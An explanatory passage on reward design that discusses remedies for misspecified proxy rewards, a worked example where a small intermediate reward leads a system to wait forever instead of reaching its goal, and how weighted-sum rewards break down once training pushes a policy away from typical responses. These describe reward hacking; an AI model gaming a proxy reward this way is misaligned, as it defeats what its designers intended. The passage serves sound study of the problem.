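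Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in a correctly designed proxy is also a gain in true utility. They acknowledge that this is hard when nobody has a full list of the omitted attributes.

The second remedy is to update the proxy regularly. At each step, the person includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, lets the system make a small change, and then chooses again. If the system moves slowly and doesn't waste resources, this guarantees improvement until the attributes left out matter as much as those included. The two remedies can also be combined. The person then includes only the most and least valuable attributes at each step, and the system holds the rest constant. Under some further assumptions, this leads to the best possible outcome.

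Adding more attributes to a reward doesn't always make it safer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate stage can stop a system from pursuing the goal itself. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but happens at most once every 100 steps, for an average of at most 1 point per step. If waiting at an intermediate stage earns 5 points per step, a system that maximizes its average reward will wait there forever.

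### The case for a sum

Weighted sums remain popular because they are simple and easy to audit. A developer can see which criteria a response met, find the one that raised its reward and change that criterion or its weight. An overall judgement may be more accurate, but it doesn't show how much each criterion contributed.

A weighted sum can also be accurate for responses like those used to fit it, even if the true reward has interactions. Suppose the true reward is helpfulness times safety, and typical responses score about 5 on each. Near that point, the reward is approximately

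5 × helpfulness + 5 × safety − 25.

For a response that scores 5.1 on both helpfulness and safety, the formula gives 26, and the true reward is 26.01. For a response that scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the formula gives 25, but the true reward is 0. A developer who tested the sum only on typical responses would find almost no error.

Training can quickly move a policy away from typical responses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its medical experiment and found that appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 training steps.
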